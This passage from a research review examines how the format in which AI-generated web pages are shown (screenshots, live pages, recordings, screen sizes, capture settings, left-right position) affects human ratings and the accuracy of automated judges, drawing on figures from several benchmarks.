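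On 92 requests from LMArena, raters preferred the generated page to markdown in 82.8% of judgments and preferred markdown in 13.9%. When the alternative was a developer's page, they preferred the developer's page in 50.0% of judgments and the generated page in 35.3%, and were neutral in the rest. On a second set of 100 requests for information, raters preferred the generated page to markdown by 90.5% to 6.5%, and the developer's page to the generated page by 55.5% to 30.0%.

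Leviathan and colleagues don't say whether raters saw screenshots or working pages. They report that raters saw "pre-cached results", so that nobody had to wait for a page to generate, but the term could refer to either stored screenshots or stored live pages. They also give no viewing time and don't say whether raters had to scroll or click.

The omission matters because both kinds of page were meant to be used. The system's instructions to the model were to build interactive applications first, even for simple questions, and the developers' brief was to make a highly interactive page. In a screenshot, a map that responds to clicks looks much like a picture of a map. With a working page, raters could reward good functions, but they could also run into the coding errors that Leviathan and colleagues say occasionally occur.

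The large lead over markdown would probably survive a change of format. Reversing it would require about 34% of all votes on the LMArena requests to switch sides, and about 42% on the second set. The comparison with the developers is less secure. The percentages on the LMArena requests match 92 votes for the developers' pages, 65 for the generated ones and 27 neutral, so the developers would have lost their lead if 14 of their votes had gone to the generated pages. Screenshots could have hurt either side. A developer who spent three to five hours on a page may have tested it more thoroughly than the model could, and screenshots would have hidden that advantage. But the model may also have built more elaborate functions, which screenshots would have hidden too. Until the format is known, the study shows which pages raters preferred, but not whether they preferred them for their looks or for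 what they could do.

### What the indirect evidence allows

An ideal experiment would show the same generated pages to some raters as screenshots and to others live, and ask everyone the same questions. Each human study of generated pages lacks one of these two conditions. Sun and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used only live sites, as did Li and colleagues when they asked two experts to re-judge WebDev Arena pairs. Chi and colleagues kept only Code Arena votes from people who had spent at least a minute with the live sites. Some evidence comes from *PerceptUI* (2026), which reports that automated judges agreed poorly with human preferences when they saw only screenshots, but people may not have the same difficulty with screenshots.

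The website experiments suggest that raters who see only screenshots of generated pages will probably judge ease of use by how the pages look. Their overall preferences will probably also depend more on looks than they would if the raters had used the pages. Screenshots would therefore favor models that write attractive pages with unreliable functions over models that write plain pages that work.

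The size of the effect is unknown, and it could well be larger for generated pages than for ordinary ones. The ten German sites all worked, and most students solved the task on each. Gao and colleagues note that generated interfaces can look good but lack functionality, and a screenshot doesn't show which buttons do nothing. A generated page that consists of text and pictures has little to try out, though, so the two formats may get nearly the same ratings.

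### Does live use give truer labels?

The argument for live pages is that people will use the page, so a label should record what happens when they do. In Thielsch and colleagues' data, ratings after use followed performance, while ratings of screenshots did not. The usual objection is that a screenshot shows every rater the same image, whereas raters on a live site may end up judging different parts of the page if, for example, one opens the menu and another tries the search box.

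Raters with the same taste can choose differently if only some of them discover a fault. Suppose page A is more attractive than page B, but A's checkout button does nothing. Raters who miss the fault might choose A with probability 0.8, while raters who find it might choose A with probability 0.2.

| Raters who find the fault | Votes for A | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| None, as with a screenshot | 80% | 68% |
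| A quarter | 65% | 54.5% |
| Half | 50% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 35% | 54.5% |
| All, as with a set task | 20% | 68% |

In this example, raters agree less when they explore the pages freely, and they agree least when half of them find the fault. But agreement can't settle the argument, because raters given screenshots agree exactly as much as raters given a set task, yet prefer the opposite page. If the page's visitors want to buy something, the raters with screenshots chose the wrong page.

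This could well have happened in Gao and colleagues' study. Raters had less than half a minute per site and clicked two or three times on each, while the coding agent had tried to build every function it could come up with. Two versions of a site from the same model may also look alike at first and differ mainly in whether their deeper functions work, so ratings could depend heavily on what each rater clicked. The similarity of the sites and the freedom to explore could therefore both have contributed to the low alpha. The researchers' server logs of the clicks might show whether raters who tried the same functions agreed more often, but the paper gives only the averages.

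Uneven exploration may also explain some of the disagreements in Li and colleagues' trial. When two experts explored working pages without a rubric, most of their disagreements were between a winner and a tie. If only one expert found a fault, that expert would name a winner while the other called a tie. Such disagreements became rarer once rubrics pointed both experts to the same features. But the experts may have differed in how readily they called a tie, and even without rubrics they seldom chose opposite winners.

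On balance, the reply is a good objection to letting raters explore without guidance, but it does little to support using screenshots instead. Some of the disagreement among live raters may accurately reflect differences in visitors' experiences. If half of a page's visitors would never touch the broken checkout, an even split among raters is a fair summary of how visitors would fare. But raters who click only two or three times have barely used a shop, and the split isn't a fair summary when raters explore much less than visitors would.

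Giving every rater the same task brings them all to the same part of the page and still lets them see how it works. Thielsch and colleagues did this and found that ratings of experienced usability closely followed performance. Sun and colleagues required evaluators to use both sites but let them choose which functions to try.

Giving raters a task has its own drawback, because the choice of task helps determine which page wins. If the task is to find a photographer's phone number, raters will favor the page that prints it at the top, even if the photographer wanted a site that shows off the pictures.

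## What do automated judges show about the information missing from a screenshot?

Automated judges predict people's votes on generated pages slightly better from a recording of the page in use than from a screenshot. In the largest test, the recording added about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on average, and more for simulations and games. This suggests that people's votes depend partly on things a still image leaves out. The evidence is indirect, because an AI model can respond to different features of a page than people do.

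### What a better prediction can show

Suppose voters use pairs of live pages and choose one from each pair. A researcher gives an automated judge a screenshot of each page and counts how often it picks the page the voters chose, then repeats the test with recordings of the pages in use. If the judge matches the voters more often with recordings, they contain information related to the votes that the judge couldn't get from the screenshots. That information is most likely something the voters also came across, such as a button that does nothing.

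We can't infer from the gain how much people's ratings would change between formats. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs, voters rejected a good-looking page because of a fault, and a judge with screenshots gets all 20 wrong. If the recordings show the fault in only five of those pairs, the judge's accuracy rises by five points, although a fault decided the vote in 20.

An automated judge's gain from using a recording instead of a screenshot can also overstate the effect on human ratings. A recording shows the same layout many times, so a model that reads images poorly may detect a clumsy heading that it missed in the screenshot but any person would have seen there.

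If an automated judge doesn't improve with more information, that information may still matter, because the judge may be using it badly. *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared three automated judges with five design experts on 50 tasks in which AI models recreated a web page from a video. With only a video of the result, the judges agreed with the experts 62%, 66% and 72% of the time. Adding the page's code lowered the first two figures to 58% and raised the third to 76%. When the judges also had a list of yes-or-no checks, adding the code helped all three. The code contained the same information in both cases, but only one judge benefited from it without the list.

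### Recordings of Code Arena pages

Chi and colleagues ran the largest test, on their 6,858 filtered Code Arena votes. To explore each page, they used a computer-use agent, which is an AI model that operates a browser by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. The agent ran on GPT 5.6 Luna and could take up to 30 steps per page. In games, the software paused the action while the agent decided what to do.

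A separate judge then predicted which page the voter had preferred. It always had the original request and the code of both pages. In some runs it also had a full-page screenshot of each opening screen, and in others it had the screenshots and the recordings. The researchers ran each comparison twice, with the pages in opposite orders, and averaged the results. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, they got these figures:

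| What the judge had | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, screenshot and recording | 69.1% |

The judge made about 100 more correct predictions with the recordings than with screenshots. No judge could get close to 100% accuracy, because single votes are noisy. When two experts re-judged WebDev Arena pairs, they matched the original voters on only 77.4% of the pairs without ties. If a similar ceiling applied here, the recordings would have closed about 15% of the gap between the judge's accuracy with screenshots and that ceiling.

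The table probably understates how much a screenshot leaves out, because the judge could also read the code, which human raters don't normally do. Code can reveal that a button has no function attached to it, so the judge had some information about the pages' behavior even without a recording.

A smaller experiment by the same team came closer to human voting conditions because the models saw no code. The team trained reward models on votes about games and tested them on 3,327 pairs. With screenshots, the models predicted about 65% of votes correctly. Sharper screenshots made almost no difference, so the models weren't simply missing small details. Recordings raised accuracy by about four percentage points, to between 68.3% and 69.3% depending on image quality.

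The agent also wrote a sentence of reasoning at each step, so the judge could have been relying on the agent's opinion. Chi and colleagues tested this on the same games with models that did have the code. Adding only the agent's actions and reasoning left accuracy at about 68.7%, while adding only the images raised it to 70.2%. So the improvement came from seeing the page in use.

GPT 5.6 Luna was the exception, as its overall accuracy as a judge didn't change significantly with its inputs. Chi and colleagues suspect that it is tuned for code and makes poor use of images, since it did well with code alone and slightly worse when they added a screenshot. Yet Luna had also operated the pages in the recordings, and those recordings gave other judges useful evidence. A model can apparently explore a page well enough to expose such evidence but fail to use it when judging.

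The accuracy figures for the main reward model vary between passages of the paper. In the introduction, accuracy rises from 68.2% with code to 70.2% with recordings added. The results section gives 69.7% for a model with the full code and 70.8% for what appears to be the best model with recordings. An appendix lists 70.07% for a selected model that had recordings but no code. The figures may differ because the researchers trained some versions on all of a page's code and others on its main file only. Recordings added between one and two points to what the model achieved with code, depending on which passages are compared.

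The researchers' filter may have increased the gain by removing quick votes, since the remaining voters had time to try out the pages. Recordings might help less in predicting the votes of people who glance at two pages and choose.

### Does the loss affect looks as well as function?

*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 requests for web pages. The researchers checked its automated judge against people on 132 of them. Four AI models answered each of these 132 requests, producing 528 pages. People scored each page for functionality and for aesthetics, then ranked the four pages for each request overall. The researchers converted the scores and rankings into pairwise comparisons and counted a match when the judge and the people picked the same winner or both had a tie.

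The full system first scores a page from its code and a screenshot. An agent then uses the page while the system records video and sound, and the judge revises its scores after the session. The researchers compared the full system with a version that had only the code and a version that had the code and one screenshot.

| Pages and question | Code | Code and screenshot | Full system | Gain over screenshot |
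|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, functionality | 30.7% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 20.8 |
| Dynamic, aesthetics | 52.4% | 29.6% | 54.6% | 25.0 |
| Dynamic, overall ranking | 55.1% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 4.6 |
| Static, functionality | 26.3% | 29.6% | 50.4% | 20.8 |
| Static, aesthetics | 51.0% | 55.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 |
| Static, overall ranking | 50.3% | 57.5% | 63.0% | 5.5 |

"Dynamic" pages are tools, dashboards, games and simulations. "Static" pages mainly present content, such as articles, data reports and marketing material, though they can still have menus and buttons.

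Agreement on functionality rose by about 21 points for both kinds of page, as one would expect if a screenshot hides whether things work. Agreement on the looks of static pages barely changed, which makes sense because a screenshot shows most of how they look.

The 25-point gain for the looks of dynamic pages is harder to believe. With code alone, the judge matched people 52.4% of the time. Adding a screenshot cut this to 29.6%, and the full system brought it back to 54.6%. Adding a screenshot can't remove information about a page's looks, so most of the gain is a recovery from something that went wrong in the screenshot version. Ties may be part of the reason, because if the judge gave several pages the same score, it would have missed every pair of those pages in which people preferred one.

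The overall rankings are a better guide. Across all the pages, agreement rose from 56.7% with a screenshot to 61.6% with the full system. That 4.9-point gain can't be attributed to the video alone, because the full system also included the agent's notes, the sound and an extra round of scoring.

The way the system scored pages mattered more than the video did. In another version, the agent still used the page, but the judge scored it step by step during the session instead of at the end. Agreement on the overall ranking fell to 40.6%, 16 points below the version with code and one screenshot. Someone who had tested only this version would have concluded that using a page makes judgments worse.

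### Judges with only a screenshot

In both of those studies, the main comparisons gave the judge code as well as pictures. Li and colleagues also tested judges that had a screenshot and nothing else, using the 654 pairs of WebDev Arena pages that their experts had labeled. The screenshot showed each page as it first opened. The figures are the share of pairs in which the judge gave the same answer as the experts, with ties allowed:

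| Judge | Screenshot | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |

A judge that always chose the second page would have been right 42% of the time, so a screenshot carries a good deal of information about which page people prefer. But removing the code lowered these judges' accuracy by nearly eight points on average, while removing the screenshot lowered it by only about one.

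The code helped the judges because it describes what the page does, including the parts that someone has to click to reach. These models are also better at reading code than at examining images. This doesn't show that people care more about code than looks, since the experts labeled the pages by using them and hardly needed the code to do so.

Screenshots probably seemed a worse basis for judging pages here than they would for an average page, because the requests called for interaction and the experts generally put working features first when labeling. Photographers' home pages, labeled for visual appeal, might have given nearly the opposite result.

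The judges also combined the two inputs poorly. The table covers direct comparisons between two pages, but when the judges scored one page at a time, four of the five agreed with the experts more often with one input than with both.

These general-purpose models may simply be poor at judging design, and a specialist model could get more from the same screenshots. *PerceptUI* describes a judge trained on human answers to questions about interface screenshots. On pairs of app screens that designers had compared for visual quality, it picked the better design 79.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for GPT-5 without special training.

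On Li and colleagues' generated pages, the specialist also agreed with the experts more often than any other judge that had only screenshots, but its lead was modest and agreement was low for all of them. The developers suggest that some preferences depended on how well a page did its job or how it responded to use, which a screenshot can't fully show. The contrast between the two tests is consistent with the screenshots, and not just the judges, limiting accuracy, but it is only suggestive because the tests used different pages and labels.

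### Why an agent that used the pages did worse

In Li and colleagues' tests, an agent that clicked through websites agreed with experts less often than the best judge that only read code and looked at a screenshot, even though using a page can reveal things a screenshot doesn't. The agent, UI-TARS-1.5, worked through a checklist for each site, and the site that passed more checks won. Its results matched the experts' labels in 60.6% of pairs, compared with 70.3% for the static judge.

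Part of that gap exists because the agent scored each site separately, while the static judge compared two sites directly, which is easier. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored one site at a time from the code, using the same kind of checklist, they reached 65.0% and 66.3%, still about five points above the agent.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in a separate set of 502 small tasks, such as clicking a tab and checking that the right view opens. People had already established that 279 of the tasks worked and 223 didn't. The published error rates imply roughly these counts:

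| Judge | Working features it called broken | Broken features it called working |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 83 of 279 | 42 of 223 |
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 28 of 279 | 97 of 223 |

GPT-4.1 and the agent were each right about 75% of the time, but they made opposite mistakes. GPT-4.1 assumed that code worked if it looked relevant. The agent was much better at catching broken features, but when it got lost, misread the screen or failed to finish a task, it attributed the problem to the page. In the main test, checklists that were too vague or too specific added to these errors.

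Most people wouldn't report a tab as missing just because they had misclicked. The agent's low score therefore reflects its skill more than how much people learn by using a page.

Li and colleagues also combined the two approaches by passing a check on an interactive feature if either the agent or the code-reading model passed it. This raised GPT-4.1's agreement from 65.0% to 66.2% and DeepSeek-V3's from 66.3% to 67.6%. Each gain amounts to only about eight pairs, so it could be due to chance. The rule also ignored the agent whenever it reported a broken feature that the other model had passed. Detecting such features was the agent's main strength, so a rule that used those reports might have raised agreement more.

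### Which pages lose most as a still image?

Screenshots seem to lose the most information for simulations and games. Chi and colleagues divided their pairs into seven categories and compared recordings with screenshots in four setups: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and two versions of the reward model. Recordings raised accuracy by an average of 2.81 points for simulations and 1.74 points for games, the two largest gains. The improvement was statistically significant in all four setups for simulations and in three for games. Across all seven categories, recordings did significantly better in 14 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in one, with no clear difference in the other 13.

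A screenshot of a game may show only the title screen, and a screenshot of a simulation shows one moment of a process that is supposed to change. People who use the page find out whether the controls respond and whether the movement looks right.

Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a game in the style of Super Mario. Their automated judge first gave the game 8.0 out of 8 for functionality, based on its code and a screenshot. All the requested parts seemed to be there. When an agent played the game, the character couldn't jump far enough to clear the first gap, and the judge lowered the score to 7.0.

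A one-point deduction seems lenient. On the system's scale, 7.0 is for pages with only minor faults, but a player who can't get past the first gap can't play most of the game. Human voters would probably have penalized it more. The recording showed the fault, but the judge's accuracy would depend on whether it gave the fault enough weight.

How well the agent plays also affects how accurately a judge predicts votes. Chi and colleagues made one set of recordings with random clicks and key presses and another with the agent choosing its actions. One reward model, trained on the random recordings, predicted 70.8% of game votes from random recordings and 73.2% from the agent's. The model had never trained on recordings like the agent's, so the improvement suggests that they showed more of what the voters had experienced.

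Playing a game can also expose faults that are hard to find in its code. In another test, Chi and colleagues collected features that users of 222 game versions had complained about or later confirmed as fixed, such as being able to stand on a platform without falling through. GPT 5.6 Sol identified 63.0% of the broken features by reading the code and 71.1% when it could also play the game.

For simulations, Yang and colleagues report that the judge with code and one screenshot matched people on aesthetics in 73.4% of comparisons but on functionality in only 46.7%. They explain that a simulation can look complete in a picture while its physics doesn't respond to anything. This is plausible, but the result doesn't show that judging from a screenshot is a bigger problem for simulations than for other pages, because the same judge matched people on functionality even less often, in 33.0% of comparisons,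 for dynamic pages as a whole. The simulation figures are also rough because the category has only 12 requests.

Pages that look finished but don't respond seem to be common among AI-generated scientific demonstrations. Dai, Wu and colleagues (*I-WebGenBench*, 2026) asked AI models to build interactive pages that explain ideas from research papers, then had software try the controls. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's pages built successfully, but its "interaction rate", apparently the share of attempted actions that changed something on the page, was between 48% and 66% depending on the subject. The true rate may be higher, because the software looked for changes in the page's list of elements and could have missed a chart redrawn inside a single element.

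People judge other pages mainly on appearance. In Chi and colleagues' data, replacing random recordings with the agent's recordings raised one model's accuracy in six of seven categories but lowered it from 70.1% to 68.4% in the seventh, designs based on a reference. When the request is to match a given design, a good picture may already contain most of what voters care about. Yang and colleagues' results on the appearance of static pages are consistent with this.

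A screenshot can also omit information about pages that aren't games. Yang and colleagues' static pages gained as much on functionality as the dynamic ones, and slightly more in the overall ranking, although the ranking difference is too small to mean much. A marketing page may be almost entirely text and pictures but still have one button that matters, such as the one that places an order.

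## How do screen size and page capture change what is rated?

Screen size can change a generated page's layout as well as its scale, so two raters may judge different arrangements of the same code. Screenshots can also differ in how much of the page they include and when they are taken. It is unknown how much these choices affect people's ratings of generated pages. There is better evidence that generated pages often break when viewed on a phone instead of a desktop screen.

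### Breakpoints

Many generated pages take their breakpoints from Tailwind, a library of ready-made styles. For example, all 13,716 pages in the Code Arena data that Chi and colleagues tested started from a template that includes it. Tailwind's *Responsive design* lists five default breakpoints: 640 pixels ("sm"), 768 ("md"), 1,024 ("lg"), 1,280 ("xl") and 1,536 ("2xl").

A style with one of these prefixes applies at the prefix's width and above, while a style without a prefix applies at every width. Developers therefore start with the phone layout and add changes for wider screens. In the guide's example, a photograph fills the width of a card with text underneath, until the screen is 768 pixels wide or more and the photograph becomes a narrow column beside the text.

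A web page's layout can change when the screen width crosses a breakpoint, whereas a picture keeps the same layout when it shrinks. A row of links can disappear behind a menu button, or a photograph can drop off the first screen. Raters on either side of the breakpoint may reasonably disagree about whether the page is crowded, because one layout can be crowded when the other isn't.

### Four things that "screen size" can mean

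Viewport width, in CSS pixels, normally decides which layout appears. Three other properties are easy to confuse with it:

- **Physical size** is the width of the screen in inches. If a 24-inch and a 27-inch monitor both have viewports 1,920 CSS pixels wide, they show the same layout, only larger on the second.
- **Pixel density** is how finely the screen draws each CSS pixel. A phone with 1,170 physical pixels across and three for every CSS pixel has a viewport of 390. Higher density makes text sharper but leaves the layout alone.
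- **Browser zoom** does change the layout on a computer. At 125% zoom, each CSS pixel takes up more of the screen, so a window that held 1,920 of them now holds 1,536.

Two raters with identical monitors can get different layouts if one of them has zoomed in. The browser's text-size setting can have a similar effect. Tailwind's "md" layout starts at a viewport width of 48 times the default text size, which is 768 pixels at the usual text size of 16 pixels. A rater who has raised the default to 20 pixels won't get that layout until the viewport is 960 pixels wide.

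If a study records only "1920 × 1080 monitor", readers can't tell which layout its raters saw. Even that much detail may be unusual. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks made up of questions about images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated the screen resolution.

### Splitting the screen in two

Kang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 100 people recruited online answered questions about pictures. All used desktop or laptop computers. Their monitors had 30 different resolutions, and the median viewport was 1,536 pixels wide.

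If a rating site splits that window equally, each page gets at most 768 pixels. Tailwind's "md" layout starts at exactly 768, so both pages would only just qualify. Any gap between them, or a scrollbar on the rating site, would put both below the breakpoint. With a 16-pixel gap, the layouts work out as follows:

| Browser window | Layout at full width | Width of each pane | Layout in each pane |
|---|---|---|---|
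| 1,280 | xl | 632 | Below sm |
| 1,440 | xl | 712 | sm |
| 1,536 | 2xl | 760 | sm |
| 1,920 | 2xl | 952 | md |
| 2,560 | 2xl | 1,272 | lg |

Raters with any of the three narrowest windows would be comparing phone or small-tablet layouts, probably believing they were desktop layouts. Side-by-side viewing would then favor models that write good narrow layouts, even on a leaderboard meant to rank desktop design. UI-Bench's fullscreen rule avoids most of this problem.

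These figures are calculated and don't measure any effect on votes. Some pages look much the same at 760 pixels as at 1,536, and people who rate web pages may have wider screens than people who answer questions about pictures.

A rating site can keep the desktop layout in a narrow pane by drawing each page 1,280 pixels wide and then shrinking it. In a 760-pixel pane, the page would appear at 59% of its normal size, and 16-pixel text would shrink to about 9.5 pixels. Raters would see the right layout but might struggle to read the text, which would favor pages with big headings and few words.

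### How often do generated pages break on another device?

In *Does It Render Everywhere?*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had eight AI tools recreate 60 web pages from screenshots. After discarding blank and faulty results, they opened the remaining 254 pages in nine combinations of device and browser, three of them on phones. Two experienced testers compared each version with the same page in Chrome on a Windows desktop, with a viewport of 1,280 by 800 pixels. They looked for visible failures such as overlapping or cut-off content, and didn't count layouts that adapted properly to a smaller screen as failures.

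Of the 203 pages in the main analysis, 139 (68%) failed in at least one setting. The published shares imply that 137 of them failed only when the device changed and two failed only when the browser changed. So for pages like these, controlling the device matters far more than controlling the browser.

Among 60 pages written by people, 40% had a failure. The rate was 26% for pages from v0, a commercial tool, and 100% for pages from the worst tool. Another tool had some of the best scores for visual match to the original at desktop width, but its failure rate was 84%. A study that used only desktop screens could therefore rank these tools quite differently from one that used phones.

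The most common cause, at 46%, was a missing "viewport tag", the line of code that sets the layout width to the phone's width. Without it, phone browsers generally lay the page out for a much wider screen and then shrink it until the text is tiny. Desktop browsers ignore the tag, so a narrow pane on a laptop isn't a reliable substitute for a phone. A page with good breakpoints but no viewport tag could look fine in a 390-pixel frame on a laptop and be almost unreadable on a real phone.

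The 68% figure may not hold for generated pages in general. A tool that copies a screenshot gets no information about how the page should look at other widths, whereas a person who asks for a new page can request a phone version. Guo and colleagues also removed layouts that depended on collapsible menus, a common way of fitting a page onto a phone. Some of the tools used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The testers recorded failures rather than preferences, so the study doesn't show how much a cut-off heading would lower a page's rating.

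### Do people give different ratings on different screens?

Direct tests, in which people rate the same sites on phones and on desktops, are hard to find, and the closest evidence is mixed.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, a 2021 review of picture-quality measures, describes a study in which people browsed the web and watched videos on devices with different screen sizes. Average opinion scores, which usually run from 1 to 5, differed by about one point between the high-end and low-end devices of the time. This large difference supports the idea that screen size affects ratings, but the expensive devices may also have been faster and had better displays, so we can't attribute it to size.

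*Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality* (2015), by contrast, found little apparent difference between types of device when it compared ratings of five photographs from people aged 20 to 30 who sat 15 to 30 inches from their screens. Physical size also had only a small effect in Kang and colleagues' experiment, where participants matched a box on the screen to a credit card so that the software could show pictures at a known size. Accuracy rose from 71.7% for pictures 2.5 inches wide to 74.4% for pictures 6.7 inches wide. But those questions had right or wrong answers, and a small picture might hurt judgments of beauty more or less than it hurts a search for a detail.

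One reason for the mixed results may be that people adapt to whatever screen they have. In *Examining Perceptions of Astronomy Images Across Mobile Platforms* (2014), focus group participants who could compare devices preferred the bigger ones. Online survey participants each saw one image on one device, and their average ratings ranged from about 6 to 8 out of 10. Some still complained about the size and resolution of images on phones, but the researchers concluded that people tend to adapt when they have nothing to compare with.

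If the same is true of web pages, a study that gives phones to one group and laptops to another could miss a difference that raters would notice if they each used both devices. But most visitors see a page on one device at a time, so ratings from separate groups may better reflect their experience.

Researchers could also let raters use their own screens. *Investigating Color Blind User Interface Accessibility via Simulated Interfaces* (2024) did so, assuming that the differences in its participants' screen sizes reflected the real world. This is a fair way to estimate an average rating if the raters' screens resemble those of the page's visitors. It is less suitable for measuring whether tastes differ, because some of the disagreement may come from the screens. Participants in that study rated screenshots, which changed size between screens but kept their layout. Live pages could also change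 layout.

Nearly all of the evidence on device size comes from studies of images, such as photographs of galaxies, that keep the same composition on a phone and a monitor. A web page with breakpoints may change its layout between the two, and these studies provide little evidence of how much that change would alter ratings.

### Choices in taking a screenshot

A screenshot shows every rater the same layout, but taking one involves choices that can help some pages and hurt others. The table lists effects expected from how browsers work, not measured effects on ratings.

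| Choice | Pages it favors | Pages it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| First screen only | Striking opening, little below it | Plain opening, good material further down |
| Full page at normal size | Finished sections all the way down | Content hidden behind tabs or menus |
| Full page shrunk to fit | Big pictures and blocks of color | Long pages with a lot of text |
| Capture with little delay | Pages that appear at once | Loading screens and opening animations |
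| Full page without scrolling first | Everything loads at the start | Images or sections that appear on scrolling |
| Viewport stretched to the page's length | Sections of fixed height | Openings designed to fill the screen |

A capture of only the first screen leaves out 90% of a ten-screen page. *LongWebBench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 490 real web pages longer than three screens in a 1,920 by 1,080 viewport. About 31% were longer than ten screens, and a few reached 30. These pages were chosen for their length, so most pages will be shorter.

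Shrinking that whole page to fit one screen is hardly better. The full image would be 1,920 pixels wide and 10,800 high. Reduced to a height of 1,080, it would be only 192 pixels wide, and normal text would be less than two pixels high. Human raters can avoid this problem by scrolling through the image at its normal size.

AI models can also have trouble with long images. Zhao and colleagues asked models to recreate each page from either one long image or a series of screen-sized pieces, and scored the results from 0 to 10. With long images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.81 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.50. With pieces, Claude rose to 6.74 and GPT-5.2 fell to 6.14, so Claude scored higher.

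Claude's low score of 3.81 came almost entirely from the long-image format. It could take only 56% of the long images as input, and the researchers scored the rest as zero. Dividing 3.81 by 0.56 gives about 6.8 for the pages it could attempt, almost the same as its score when the images were split into pieces. The models in this test built pages and did not judge them, but an automated judge with the same input limit would fail on long pages for reasons unrelated to their design.

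The timing of a screenshot can affect how finished an animated page looks. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models copy animated pages, includes a portfolio that opens with an animated icon on a dark screen. Brown and orange layers then sweep upward, a name appears letter by letter, and four photographs fade in one by one. An early screenshot would show little more than the dark screen. GLM 5.3 Flash's copy left out the loading screen and the sweeping layers. It lost points on the benchmark, but in an early screenshot it could look more finished than a faithful copy.

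Waiting longer before taking a screenshot gives opening animations time to finish, but it doesn't reveal content that depends on scrolling. Many pages don't load an image until the visitor scrolls near it, and some keep whole sections invisible until the visitor reaches them. A full-page screenshot can include these areas before anything has triggered them, so they appear blank.

*ScreenParse* (2026) is a collection of screenshots for training models to identify the parts of a screen. Its software has a full-page mode that scrolls through the page first so that delayed images load, but the collection uses only the first screen, at 1,440 by 900 pixels, with CSS animations turned off to keep captures consistent. Turning off animations wouldn't necessarily reveal a section that stays hidden until the user scrolls to it, and it would remove movement that some raters might like.

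Designers often make a page's opening section exactly as tall as the viewport. Some capture methods stretch the viewport to the length of the page before taking the picture, which can ruin this design. For example, if the viewport is 800 pixels high and a full-height opening is followed by 4,000 pixels of other content, the software stretches the viewport to 4,800 pixels. The opening then grows to the same height and fills the whole image, leaving no room for the other content.

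Raters can't easily tell these capture errors from bad design. *WebCoder* (2026), which trains models to write web pages, instructs an automated judge to score strictly from the screenshot. One of the judge's scores covers rendering faults, including blank pages, large areas of solid color without content, and broken images. If the screenshot software never scrolled, the judge would lower the page's score for gaps that a visitor would never see.

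Researchers can check for such errors when a page already has a trusted screenshot. *AUV-Bench* saved offline copies of web pages, re-rendered each one at the matching viewport size, and compared the result with the original screenshot. A newly generated page has no earlier screenshot to compare with, but someone could scroll through the live page and check that the new screenshot matches it.

### Settings in recent studies

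Recent studies use quite different screens. Some show pages only at desktop size, while others include phones or tablets:

| Study | Screen | What the judge or model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction-as-a-Judge | 1,280 × 800 | Full-page screenshot, with recordings in some tests |
| LongWebBench | 1,920 × 1,080 | Full page, as one image or in pieces |
| UI-Bench | Desktop | Whole live page in fullscreen |
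| UXBench | Desktop and phone views | Live page |
| OpenSkillEval | Phone and tablet | Separate screenshots for each device |

Interaction-as-a-Judge used the 1,280-pixel setting for its automated judge, while the Code Arena voters had used their own screens. Tailwind's "xl" layout starts at 1,280 pixels, so the judge saw that layout. A voter who viewed two previews side by side in a 1,536-pixel window would have seen the "sm" layout of both. Some of the judge's wrong predictions could therefore come from seeing a different layout from the voter's. Comparing the judge's accuracy for voters with wide and narrow previews would test this, if the site logged the widths.

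Jung and colleagues acknowledge that UI-Bench's results may not apply to mobile layouts, so their ranking of website-building tools is best read as a ranking of desktop design. v0 finished ninth out of ten in that ranking but had the fewest failures across devices in Guo and colleagues' later tests. This is only a hint that the order might change on phones, because the two studies used different versions and tasks.

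*UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included a phone view in its human ratings. Six people with design or front-end experience rated 41 websites after an AI agent had revised them in response to critiques by different AI models. They scored seven qualities from 1 to 5, including how easy the page was to scan and how well it helped people recover from mistakes. Their instructions were to explore beyond the first screen, switch to a phone view for qualities that involved mobile use, and count faults that appeared only in that view.

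Showing raters a page on both a desktop and a phone catches problems that a desktop-only study would miss, but asking for one score combines their judgments of the two screens. If a menu works on a desktop and fails on a phone, one rater might take off one point and another three, even if they agree completely about each version. Researchers could not separate the two judgments afterward.

*OpenSkillEval* (2026), which tests add-on skills for AI agents, scores phone and tablet screenshots separately. A page gets the top score of 5 if its content rearranges cleanly, and a 1 if it appears at desktop width and visitors have to zoom and scroll. A missing viewport tag causes this kind of failure, which a rating based only on a desktop screen would miss.

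## Does it matter which page is on the left or seen first?

A page's position could well affect which page raters choose, but nobody appears to have published a test of this with people comparing generated pages. In the closest public data, from WebDev Arena, votes split almost evenly between the two positions. Even a small bias would matter for rankings. If 55% of raters chose the left-hand page when two pages were equally good, a model that always appeared on the left would gain about 35 rating points, while agreement between raters would hardly change.

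### Side and order

Side is where a page appears, left or right. Order is which page the rater looks at first. On a split screen, side usually determines order, because people who read English tend to start on the left, while people who read Arabic or Hebrew may start on the right. When a rater opens two pages one after the other in the same window, the pages have an order but no side.

The side a page appears on can matter even if raters look at both pages equally. If a rater's window is too narrow and cuts off the edge of the right-hand page, that page looks worse for a reason unrelated to its code.

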